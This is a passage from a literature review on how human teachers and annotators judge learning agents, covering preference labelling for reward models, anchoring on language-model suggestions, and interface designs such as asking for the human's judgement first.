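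In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to a trait such as keeping its distance. Showing people the agents' disagreements helped significantly in one comparison, mostly because the separate summary of one agent happened to show that agent only in the bottom lane. The disagreements did not make people more confident or satisfied in either experiment.

These people had not taught either agent, and the ranking rule may suit teaching less well because feedback often changes what an agent values. Suppose the old policy assigns a value of 0.9 to its own end state and 0.2 to the new policy's, while the new policy assigns 0.9 to its own and 0.2 to the old policy's. Each end state then has a joint value of 1.1, so the importance is 0, even though the policies rank the two states in opposite order. The rule gives high scores only when both agents' values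 broadly favor the same outcome. A system for teachers might work better if it looked for cases where the two policies end up in very different situations and let the teacher decide which is preferable.

The use of six ready-made policies also limits Solomon and colleagues' results. Each policy had finished training and followed a consistent set of preferences, so the differences between two of them were probably easy to see. A live agent that changes a little with every correction could get worse too gradually for a single comparison to show, or become erratic in ways that five seconds of play would not reveal. Participants also had a clear scoring rule, whereas people teaching their own preferences may be less sure what counts as an improvement.

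### The assumption that feedback helps

Solomon and colleagues expected people to assume that an update was an improvement. They based this on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and on studies in which people kept trusting a model after an update made it worse. They interpret the 42.0% as a sign of this bias and the 72.7% as evidence that a well-chosen board counteracts it.

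But some of the errors in the same-board group probably had a simpler cause. In the notice-only group, 35% of updates failed to help on average, but only 26% failed to help on the feedback board. At least a quarter of the updates that failed to help on average must therefore have improved play on that board. Someone who watched such an update and adopted it had judged correctly what they saw. Most updates also helped, so adopting one when in doubt was sensible. The notice-only group could have shown what people assume without any evidence, but nobody asked them whether the agent had improved.

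Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that a simulated object detector was updating correctly. Among people who gave feedback, those who saw the detector become more accurate agreed more strongly than those who saw no change, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Those who saw it get worse did not differ significantly from either group. This could mean that people notice improvement more readily than decline, but with about 26 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

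People can also think an agent is learning when it is not. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 experiments on teaching robots. In several of them, the robot did not learn from the interaction, but scripted movements or a responsive gaze made some of these robots seem to adapt. Their teachers exaggerated actions, changed their timing and adjusted their demonstrations, none of which could affect what the robot did later. The review is preliminary because its 20 papers come from the reference list of a single article.

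Teachers can also make the opposite error. Dallas and colleagues point out that a robot may update continuously while its teacher notices nothing until its behaviour has changed enough to see. A false impression of learning can sometimes be useful, too. In one experiment they describe, a robot learned only after all the demonstrations were over but changed its position between them. Its teachers put more weight on giving varied demonstrations than teachers whose robot stayed still, and their robot performed better as a result.

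A learner's replies can create the same impression as its movements. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), 11 people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. Nine thought they had taught it well. Five said the robot's spoken replies after each move had convinced them that it understood, until it started making mistakes. Four partly blamed themselves for its failures, for example because they had skipped a move. Teachers who blame themselves may repeat a good demonstration when the fault lies in how the robot learns.

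Teachers also have to decide when to stop. In an experiment in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught an agent a rule by placing cards. They earned an extra dollar if they ended the session at the moment the agent had learned the rule, and less the further they were from that moment. One version of the agent gave feedback that took account of what the teacher probably believed it knew. People teaching this version tried to stop too early less often, but the difference was only marginally significant.

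### What observers infer from watching an agent learn

In most of these experiments, teachers formed their beliefs about the agent while trying to change it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, removed the teaching to study what people infer from behaviour alone. They first asked nine people to think aloud while watching a Q-learning agent find its way across a frozen lake. People who saw the training in short clips made about three times as many comments as those who saw it without breaks, so the researchers used clips in a larger study.

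In that study, 34 people from Prolific watched two simulated robots. One learned by Q-learning to clean up two patches of dirt and leave a room without breaking vases. The other, a robotic arm, used a neural network to learn to push a box of medication across a table. Participants saw three clips of each robot, from the early, middle and late stages of training. They imagined themselves as the robot's teacher but could not intervene. After each clip they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, then answered questions about its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning.

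Participants' estimates of progress were fairly good on average, rising from clip to clip as the robots' actual performance did. Participants also thought the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the arm later on, which matched the true learning curves. If they had only assumed that training helps, they would have had no reason to reverse the order. But both robots eventually mastered their tasks, so nobody had to recognize an agent that was getting worse, which was the hardest judgement in Solomon and colleagues' experiment.

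The 816 written answers contained 1,105 separate inferences, which the researchers sorted into four types for each question:

| Question | What people inferred |
|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving the task, doing it well, learning about the surroundings, or no goal |
| Knowledge | What the task requires, how to carry it out, what is in the surroundings, or none |
| Decisions | Random or exploratory, based on experience, based on expected outcomes, or none |
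| Learning | By exploring, from feedback, by reasoning, or not at all |

These inferences changed as training went on. In the early clips, people often wrote that a robot knew too little or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but such answers had almost disappeared by the last clips. Participants also rated all four topics as increasingly relevant to understanding the robot.

People judged the robots' performance more accurately than they understood how the robots worked. Some thought the arm was trying to place the medication safely for the patient, but its reward depended only on distances and on getting the box to the target. In the first study, someone said the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but safety was not part of its reward either. Others believed the cleaning robot was calculating a route, had divided the room into quadrants, or was trying to detect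 the furniture. A basic Q-learning agent does none of these things, because it only keeps an estimate for each action in each square.

Such mistakes could lead to bad feedback. A teacher who thinks the arm already cares about safety has no reason to correct a fast but successful push. A teacher who thinks the cleaning robot has a map may expect a correction near one vase to carry over to the others, but the robot has to learn about each square separately.

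The wording of the questions probably encouraged some of these answers. "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?" implies that the robot has goals, although a few people replied that it had none. One researcher did the main coding and colleagues reviewed the categories, but there was no measure of how often two coders would agree. About three-quarters of the participants were men. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of inference people make than of how common each kind is.

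The same 34 people also described how they would help each robot if they could. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed these 204 answers and found that people sometimes judged a robot's behaviour against its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and sometimes against the demands of the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). The first comparison helps a teacher decide whether to keep an update, and the second whether to rely on the agent. A teacher who confuses the two might reject a real improvement because the robot still fails, or delegate to a robot that has improved but is not yet good enough.

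Many of the suggestions would not have fitted any of the teaching interfaces described so far. People wanted to give the robot a map, tell it what the vases were, add a sensor or remove some of the furniture. They seemed to assume that the robot could use a fact it was told, which neither of these learners could do. Others would have left the robot alone, either because it had mastered the task or because they wanted it to explore. A system that records only button presses would treat this deliberate silence the same as inattention.

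## Explanations and model suggestions in preference labelling and text annotation

A preference label shows which of two clips or answers a person liked better but not why, so a model has to infer the reasons. Annotators may choose differently if they learn something new about the agent or first see another model's suggestion, and the model learning from their labels will then infer different reasons.

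### How preference labels train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps for training language models. Developers first train a model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model that scores each answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Robots and game-playing agents can learn in a similar way from preferences between short clips of behaviour.

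The reward model learns by predicting people's choices. If it gives two options the scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that an annotator will prefer the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator will pick the first option. Each label changes the scores in proportion to the prediction error. That error is 0.27 if the annotator picks the first option and 0.73 if they pick the second, so the surprising label has about 2.7 times the effect. Annotators who see the model's choice and go along with it therefore do not give the labels that would have changed its scores most.

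### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The formula doesn't define what the scores measure. Researchers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and ignore what might happen afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people also consider how capable the agent is. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road well away from it.

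Suppose arriving by the cliff road earns 10 points, arriving by the long road earns 6, and falling off loses 50. A car that stays on the cliff road 99% of the time averages 9.4 points there, so it should take that road. A car that stays on it 90% of the time averages only 4, so it should take the long road. An annotator who overrates the second car will prefer the clip of the cliff road and teach the car to take a road it can't handle.

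In the model that Dandekar and colleagues propose, the score of a clip is

$$R = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ is the policy the annotator expects the agent to follow after training, $A$ is the advantage of each action compared with that policy, and $\alpha$ reflects how consistently the annotator's choices follow these values. MacGlashan and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to model praise and criticism, but they compared each action with the agent's current behaviour.

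The best belief for an annotator to hold isn't necessarily that the agent will become perfect. It is the one whose preferences lead to the best policy that training on the given pairs can produce. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the cost of a mistaken belief. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by $\delta$, then

$$J_{\text{trained}} \;\geq\; J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

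where $J$ is the total reward that the trained policy can expect. The mistake matters only if it makes a worse action look like the best one, which means that the chosen action can be worse by at most $\delta$. In the worst case the agent faces that situation at every step, and the discounted steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a misjudgement of 1 point can therefore cost up to 10.

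The proof assumes that clips last a single step, that annotators never choose at random, and that the agent learns each situation separately and follows every preference. Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to several mistakes by using the largest one. That seems too optimistic when two mistakes concern the same situation, because an annotator who overrates one action by $\delta$ and underrates its alternative by $\delta$ could choose an action that is almost $2\delta$ worse.

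They also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven board with cliffs. The agent made some of its moves at random, and the simulated annotators assumed a particular share of random moves. When half of the moves were random, annotators who knew this produced agents with an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for annotators who assumed that none were. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, annotators who assumed no random moves produced better agents than those who knew the true share (average returns of 3.11 and 1.47).

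### The effect of one video

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real preferences by asking people to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws and overtook a slower car safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be more dangerous if the car copied it badly.

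The researchers collected data from 259 people, kept the 146 who passed their checks, and randomly dropped eight so that each group had 46. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, the effect size, was 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

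Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the safe drive). The experiment therefore shows that two very different videos lead to different preferences, but not that either video changes what people would have chosen without one.

The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have affected which answers those were, and if so, the answers analysed were not fully comparable between groups. Seeing a crash might also make people think about accidents in general rather than about this car's ability. In support of the researchers' account, GPT-4 rated comments about the car's skills as less favourable when they came from people who had seen the crash. Nobody trained a car on the labels, so it is unknown whether either group's preferences would have produced a better driver.

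Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators the agent's current behaviour between rounds of labelping, and insist that the clips be representative, because a developer could steer preferences by hiding failures. This advice partly conflicts with the results of Solomon and colleagues, whose participants chose best between two policies after seeing the board where the policies differed most. Such a board helps people decide whether to accept an update, but it is a biased sample of what the agent can do. A system that uses both kinds of clip would have to tell people which kind they are seeing.

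### Displays, training and the wording of the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way the algorithm assumes they do, rather than changing the algorithm's assumptions to match people.

They worked mainly with two assumptions. The first, partial return, is that people prefer the clip with more reward. The second, regret, is that people prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how much each one loses compared with the best available decision. In their delivery game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

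Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the destination. In clip A it makes two moves towards it, and in clip B it makes two moves away and picks up a coin. Clip A earns −2 points and clip B −1, so partial return favours B. But at the start the vehicle could expect 50 − 10 = 40 points. After clip A it can still achieve that total (−2 now and 42 to come), while after clip B it can achieve only 37 (−1 now and 38 to come), so clip B has a regret of 3. Under the formula for choices, an annotator who judges by partial return prefers A with a probability of 27%, and one who judges by regret with a probability of 95%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong one will misinterpret the annotator's label.

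Everyone in the experiments first learned the game's rules and scoring. The researchers then measured how well each assumption predicted people's choices, compared with a control group:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number for each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to use it, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
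| Trained people to use it, then changed the game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

The display had an effect even though nobody told participants to use it. Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a second game, perhaps because it tired them. They reported more difficulty focusing and following the method than people trained on partial return did. Their choices may also have had less room to change, since the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

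For the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had better immediate outcomes moved people towards partial return, while asking which reflected better decision-making had little effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, with ten people per group, the decision-making question again had no significant effect. Asking which path people would prefer to start with moved them towards regret (p < 0.05), but the researchers had written that question to encourage a third way of choosing.

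The p-values come from tests that compared individual labels. Each person gave up to 50 labels, and labels from the same person tend to be alike, so the evidence from groups of nine or ten people is weaker than the p-values make it seem.

Labels that fitted the intended assumption usually led to better learned rewards, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this by comparing curves rather than with a statistical test. The main exception was the group that learned to use partial return and labelled the same game. Their choices fitted the assumption better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from them performed comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to the fact that several rewards can explain the same labels. Getting people to label predictably is therefore not enough, because their labels may still lack information the learner needs.

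The display is also the hardest of these changes to use in practice. The researchers could show correct numbers because they had written the scoring rule, but a real system would have to show its own estimate of the reward. If annotators followed that estimate as readily as participants followed the correct numbers, their labels would mostly confirm the reward model's existing predictions.

### When a language model suggests the labels

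Text annotation provides more direct evidence about suggestions, because a language model can label the text first and a person can then check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using a task on which people often disagree for good reasons. Annotators read quotes from conversations about vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal. The preregistered experiment involved 410 people, including those in a smaller replication with conversations from Boston, though the number in the published abstract is 350.

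In each condition, five people labelled each of 200 New York quotes. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of themes from GPT-4, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with GPT-4's choices already highlighted.

A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did, depending on the format. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 38% with the highlighted format. Telling people that the list came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found it.

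Taking a majority vote made the influence look larger than it was for any one person. If annotators decide independently and all themes are equally easy to recognize, a majority rate of 40% means that each person chose a suggested theme about 45% of the time, and a majority rate of 84% means about 70%. Under these assumptions, a rise of 25 percentage points in individual choices becomes a rise of 44 points in the final labels. They are crude assumptions, since some themes are much more obvious than others, but the calculation shows why adding annotators doesn't cancel out a suggestion that all of them have seen. With more than five people, the rise in the final labels would be even larger.

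The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. In the unassisted labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotes. When annotators had GPT-4's list, it had 19 quotes and tied for second most common. A health department using the second set of labels could design a different campaign.

Suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, which penalizes missed and unnecessary labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, a second model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A company that measures its model against labels the model has influenced will overestimate the model's performance.

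People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people without suggestions, so there is no sign that they had stopped reading. But the checks used quotes on which nearly everyone agreed, so they would not have shown whether people had become less careful with difficult quotes.

### Whether suggestions save time

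Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 78 seconds with GPT-4's list and 66 seconds with the highlighted form. Schroeder and colleagues had expected suggestions to speed people up, but the experiment gives no sign that they do. It doesn't show that suggestions slow people down either, because people who saw them also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time.

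Other tasks have given different results. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators marked errors in translations, and some of them started from errors that an AI had already marked. Those with AI help took 52 seconds per segment of text, compared with 58 seconds for those without it. The saving looks much larger per marked error (31 seconds compared with 71) because annotators with AI help marked about twice as many errors per segment (1.7 compared with 0.8, calculated by dividing time per segment by time per error). They did more work in slightly less time if the extra errors were real, but if many were trivial, they mainly approved marks that they would not have made themselves.

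*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small check in which two annotators judged the emotions in 40 pieces of text. Labelling without the model's suggestions took them about 50% longer than correcting its labels, and agreement was only slightly lower. This is very weak evidence, because there were only two annotators and they did the unassisted work second. But it fits a simple explanation for the mixed results, that suggestions save time when people can check them quickly but not when they have to think through the text anyway.

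People's attitudes toward AI may also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer of its errors in place. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and more than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey. The experiment also varied the AI's accuracy on the first three tables, but this did not affect how people handled the next seven. This result is closer to the weak order effects in the face detector study than to the stronger ones among students who used the video search tool.

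### Adding reasons to the suggestion

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of a suggested label from the effect of the reasons for it. In the system it describes, a language model labels each text and explains its choice. A verifier model then uses features of the text, the label and the explanation to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong, and people relabel the most doubtful cases.

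Participants in the experiment received no help, the model's label, or the label with its explanation. Megagon Labs, where some of the researchers work, reports that the explanations improved accuracy in judging how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. There were no significant differences in the other task, identifying the position a text takes on an issue.

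When the model's suggested label was correct, people were more accurate the more help they saw. When it was wrong, seeing the label made them less accurate than having no help, and adding the explanation made no difference.

In terms of the anchoring model, the explanations seem to have led people to accept more correct labels but not more incorrect ones. This is better than what Ghai and colleagues found among people who knew little about their task. But the explanations did not help people correct wrong labels, which is the main reason to have people in such a system. The verifier sends them labels that are probably doubtful, much as uncertainty sampling does.

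*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the same difficulty in fact-checking. People received the sentences on which an AI fact-checker was less confident. The AI was significantly less accurate than they were on those sentences, so copying its verdicts would lower their accuracy on average. Its output also included search results and verified quotations from websites, which could help a rater even when the verdict was wrong.

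This difference between a verdict and the evidence for it may explain some of the disagreement between studies. People can compare a quotation with the sentence, but an explanation that only restates the label more fluently can persuade them without helping them to judge, because it contains nothing they can check.

### Critiques written by models

A critique points out what is wrong with an answer instead of defending a label. OpenAI tested model-written critiques of summaries in 2022 and of computer code in 2024. The critiques helped people find more flaws, though the 2024 model also reported bugs that did not exist. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable and their errors are probably harder to spot. The experiments also focused on flaws that people could confirm by looking at the summary or the code.

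Fact-checking assistants that show quotations also follow this approach by giving the rater something to verify. Preference labels often depend on qualities that are harder to verify. A rater can test a line of code identified as faulty in a critique, but has no similar way to check the criticism that an answer to a grieving user is too cold. A rater who had liked the answer's directness may change their mind only because the criticism sounds plausible. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to compare answers either with or without critiques and then trained a model on each set of preferences.

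The size of the effect may also have changed since these studies, because newer models appear to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters.

### What anchoring means when no answer is correct

In most of the earlier experiments, anchoring meant that a teacher accepted a wrong answer. But there are no agreed answers for the themes in vaccination quotes or for most preferences between chatbot replies. GPT-4's list may have misled Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, or reminded them of themes they had overlooked among the 20 available.

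Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should first ask whether a label reflects a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research to distinguish four kinds of response:

- A genuine preference is a real attitude, ideally one that stays stable over time and across different wordings.
- A constructed preference is one that people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant.
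- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as misreading the task.

They looked for these in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

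These figures cover only labels already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that most labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also used the content of the exchange to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings were classed as non-attitudes. It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. About 20% of similar pairs in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart, but the paper also reports a rate of 56% for the median annotator. The two are hard to reconcile unless a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs.

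A suggestion affects each kind of response differently. If someone has a settled preference and a model's rationale leads them to choose the other answer, the label misrepresents their preference. If asked again later without the rationale, they would probably choose the answer they originally preferred.

When people form a preference while labelling, the rationale they read becomes one of the considerations behind it. An annotator might score the reply about Kanye West near 87 after reading a comment that it is balanced, but near 54 after reading that it is evasive. Neither is the true score, so it would be more useful to know whether the annotator would keep their score after reading both comments.

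A suggested score can bias labels even when annotators have no real opinion of their own (a non-attitude). If 100 people rate a greeting at random, their differences tend to cancel out, but if they all see a suggested score of 80, many will settle near it. The reward model will then learn the suggesting model's preferences as if they were human ones. The labels will also look more reliable because annotators agree more, as they did when Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's choices.

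Suggestions can also change how annotators interpret a label. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and supportive to another. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's use of the theme "health education and support" barely matched that of unassisted annotators (F1 score of 0.20), but was much closer to that of annotators who had seen GPT-4's list (0.76). Those annotators may have adopted GPT-4's usage without noticing. A shared interpretation could be an improvement if the project had defined the theme poorly, but the people running the project, not the model, should choose it.

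### Measuring the pull without a correct label

It is possible to measure how strongly a suggestion pulls people even when there is no correct answer. Researchers could randomly suggest answer A to half of the annotators and answer B to the other half. Suppose a share $q$ of people would choose A on their own, and everyone copies the suggestion with probability $w$. The difference between the two halves in how many people choose A is then

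$$\big[(1-w)\,q + w\big] - (1-w)\,q = w$$

If half of the people would choose A unaided and the copying rate is 0.3, then 65% choose A when the model suggests A and 35% choose it when the model suggests B. The 30-point difference is the copying rate. Adding a rationale to each suggestion and comparing the new difference with this one would show how much the rationales add to copying.

This measures influence but doesn't show whether the influence was harmful. To judge that, researchers could ask the same people again some weeks later without any suggestion. If people revert, the earlier label was probably never their view, and if they keep it, they may now hold that view. However, a persuasive argument can have lasting effects even if it isn't a good one.

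Discarding inconsistent annotators can also change the overall ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

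### A platform for testing, and working pipelines

*Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) presents an open-source platform that could support such experiments. The platform collects people's preferences between clips of an agent and can add explanations to the clips before people compare them. It comes with three explanation methods and lets researchers add others, including saliency maps, policy summaries and explanations of the reward. Chouliaras and colleagues suggest that explanations could reduce people's mental load or help them diagnose an agent's failures.

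Chouliaras and colleagues have not tested either idea. In their experiments with the games Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, a program supplied the preferences by picking the clip with the higher true score. They report that turning on the explanations did not change the results and only made the experiments longer, as one would expect when the teacher cannot read them. They tested the website with up to 1,000 scripted bots, and the median response time stayed below 0.1 seconds at peak load. The platform can probably handle a large study, but it has not yet produced evidence about annotators.

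Evidence from the annotation pipelines used to train commercial models would be even more valuable. No company seems to have published a comparison of its annotators' preferences with and without a model's suggestion, rationale or critique. Lambert notes that large technology companies often keep their leading research to themselves, so they may have made such comparisons privately. Paid annotators who work with the same guidelines for months might resist suggestions better than the crowdworkers in these studies, or they might have more reason to accept them quickly.

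Existing public data can't settle the question. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. Detecting anchoring would also require a record of what each annotator had on screen when choosing.

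## Experiments on reducing anchoring

People may copy a model's answer once they have seen it, so one possible remedy is to ask for their own answer first. Ghai and colleagues suggested this after finding signs of anchoring in their income experiment, and also suggested several other changes that they did not test. Most experiments on such remedies concern decision support, where people use a finished model, so the results may not apply to a model that is still learning.

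### What the proposed remedies should do

Asking for the teacher's judgement before showing the model's answer should reduce copying sharply, because the model's answer can then affect a label only if the teacher goes back and changes it. Workload should rise, since the teacher has to think about every case and then read the model's answer. Annotators who check a model's labels can save work by overlooking errors, as those in *Bias in the Loop* did to a small extent, and asking for their judgement first removes this shortcut. Teaching has an advantage over decision support here, because a labelling system can store the teacher's answers from before and after seeing the model's and train on the first, whereas a doctor has to settle on one diagnosis.

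Another proposal is to show teachers some of the model's reasons but not its prediction, so that they have no answer to copy. They may still infer one. In the income task, for example, a row of green bars could lead teachers to copy a prediction of high income that the model never made. They would also have to work out more for themselves, although they would have less to read. Ghai and colleagues also advise against showing fewer features than their study did, because people mostly criticize the features they can see.

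With progressive disclosure, the system starts with a simple explanation and adds detail in steps. This should lower workload, especially early on, when a simple explanation may be enough to expose the model's flaws. How it affects copying probably depends on when the teacher sees the model's prediction. A teacher who sees it first can accept it and skip the rest, whereas showing it last gives the teacher time to form an opinion.

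The system could also consider explanations when it chooses queries. Ghai and colleagues suggest favouring explanations that are easy to judge, differ from earlier ones, or involve features that nobody has examined yet. Explanations that are easy to judge should reduce effort and copying, since people probably copy most when they are unsure. However, the learner may gain less from these cases than from the ones it finds hardest.

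### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people reflect. They analysed data from 199 people on Mechanical Turk, who picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave reasons for each substitute, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

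In one design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they answered first and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. The table compares these designs with interfaces that showed the suggestion and reasons at once, and with no AI:

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
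| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to reflect reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions by 0.36 standard deviations and raised correct answers in those cases by 0.66. This gain was less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two.

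People found the forced designs more complex, though not more mentally demanding. They also tended to trust and prefer the interfaces they did worse with when the AI was wrong. The waiting design is also slow, since waiting 30 seconds on each of 1,000 queries takes more than eight hours.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced reflection mainly benefits people with a high need for cognition. Their results on the full task support this. When the AI was wrong, these people went from 2% to 11% correct, while the others did not improve significantly. But both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (by 21 and 17 percentage points).

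Forced reflection did not improve overall accuracy, because people also rejected more good suggestions. The table implies that when the AI was right, they chose correctly about 67% of the time with forced reflection, compared with 72% with immediate explanations. This trade-off should be more favourable in active learning, where the model is often wrong about the cases it selects. If the AI had been right about only half of the meals and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have been about 40% with immediate explanations, 44% with no AI and 47% with forced reflection. The benefit could therefore be larger for teachers, though people would probably trust an AI less, and so copy it less, if it were wrong that often.

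### More time with the answer on screen

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, left the AI's answer on screen and varied how long people had to consider it. In the first experiment, 47 people from Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its answers in the test were right. On eight of the 36 questions, the researchers had reversed a correct answer.

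People disagreed with these reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On average, each extra second added about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

The reversed answers were probably easier to catch than ordinary mistakes. The AI also made about seven genuine errors on the other 28 questions, where people disagreed with only about 10% of its answers however long they had. Even if every disagreement was justified, people caught at most about 40% of the genuine errors. A model trained on two cases may make mistakes as obvious as the reversed answers, so extra time could help its teachers, but it would probably help the teachers of a mature model less.

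In the second experiment, 479 people answered questions either without AI or with one of four versions of it. All four versions allowed an average of 17.5 seconds per question, but two gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. One of these two also labelled the AI's confidence as low or high. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people who saw this label were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36.2–37.5% in the other AI groups. People without AI were right 61.8% of the time on the same questions, so most of the harm from the AI's errors remained. Across all questions, accuracy was 61–62% in every group.

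Extra time alone had little effect here (37.5%), which suggests that the label mattered more. But nobody saw the label without the extra time, so the experiment can't show what the label does alone. Rastogi and colleagues also found that people who got the extra time without the label agreed less with the AI's confident answers. These people may have come to distrust the AI because they got extra time only when it was unsure.

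The scheme itself would not carry over well to active learning. It makes time for the long pauses by hurrying people through the AI's confident answers, but uncertainty sampling selects few of those, so almost every query would get 25 seconds. Telling teachers that the model is unsure takes almost no time, but they may stop noticing the message if it is nearly always true.

### Experts who judge first

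*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise them.

Radiologists who saw the AI's flags immediately reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing the flags (p = 0.07, one-tailed). The difference came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% against 65%). For critical findings, the difference was only two percentage points, perhaps because radiologists looked harder for those regardless of what the AI showed.

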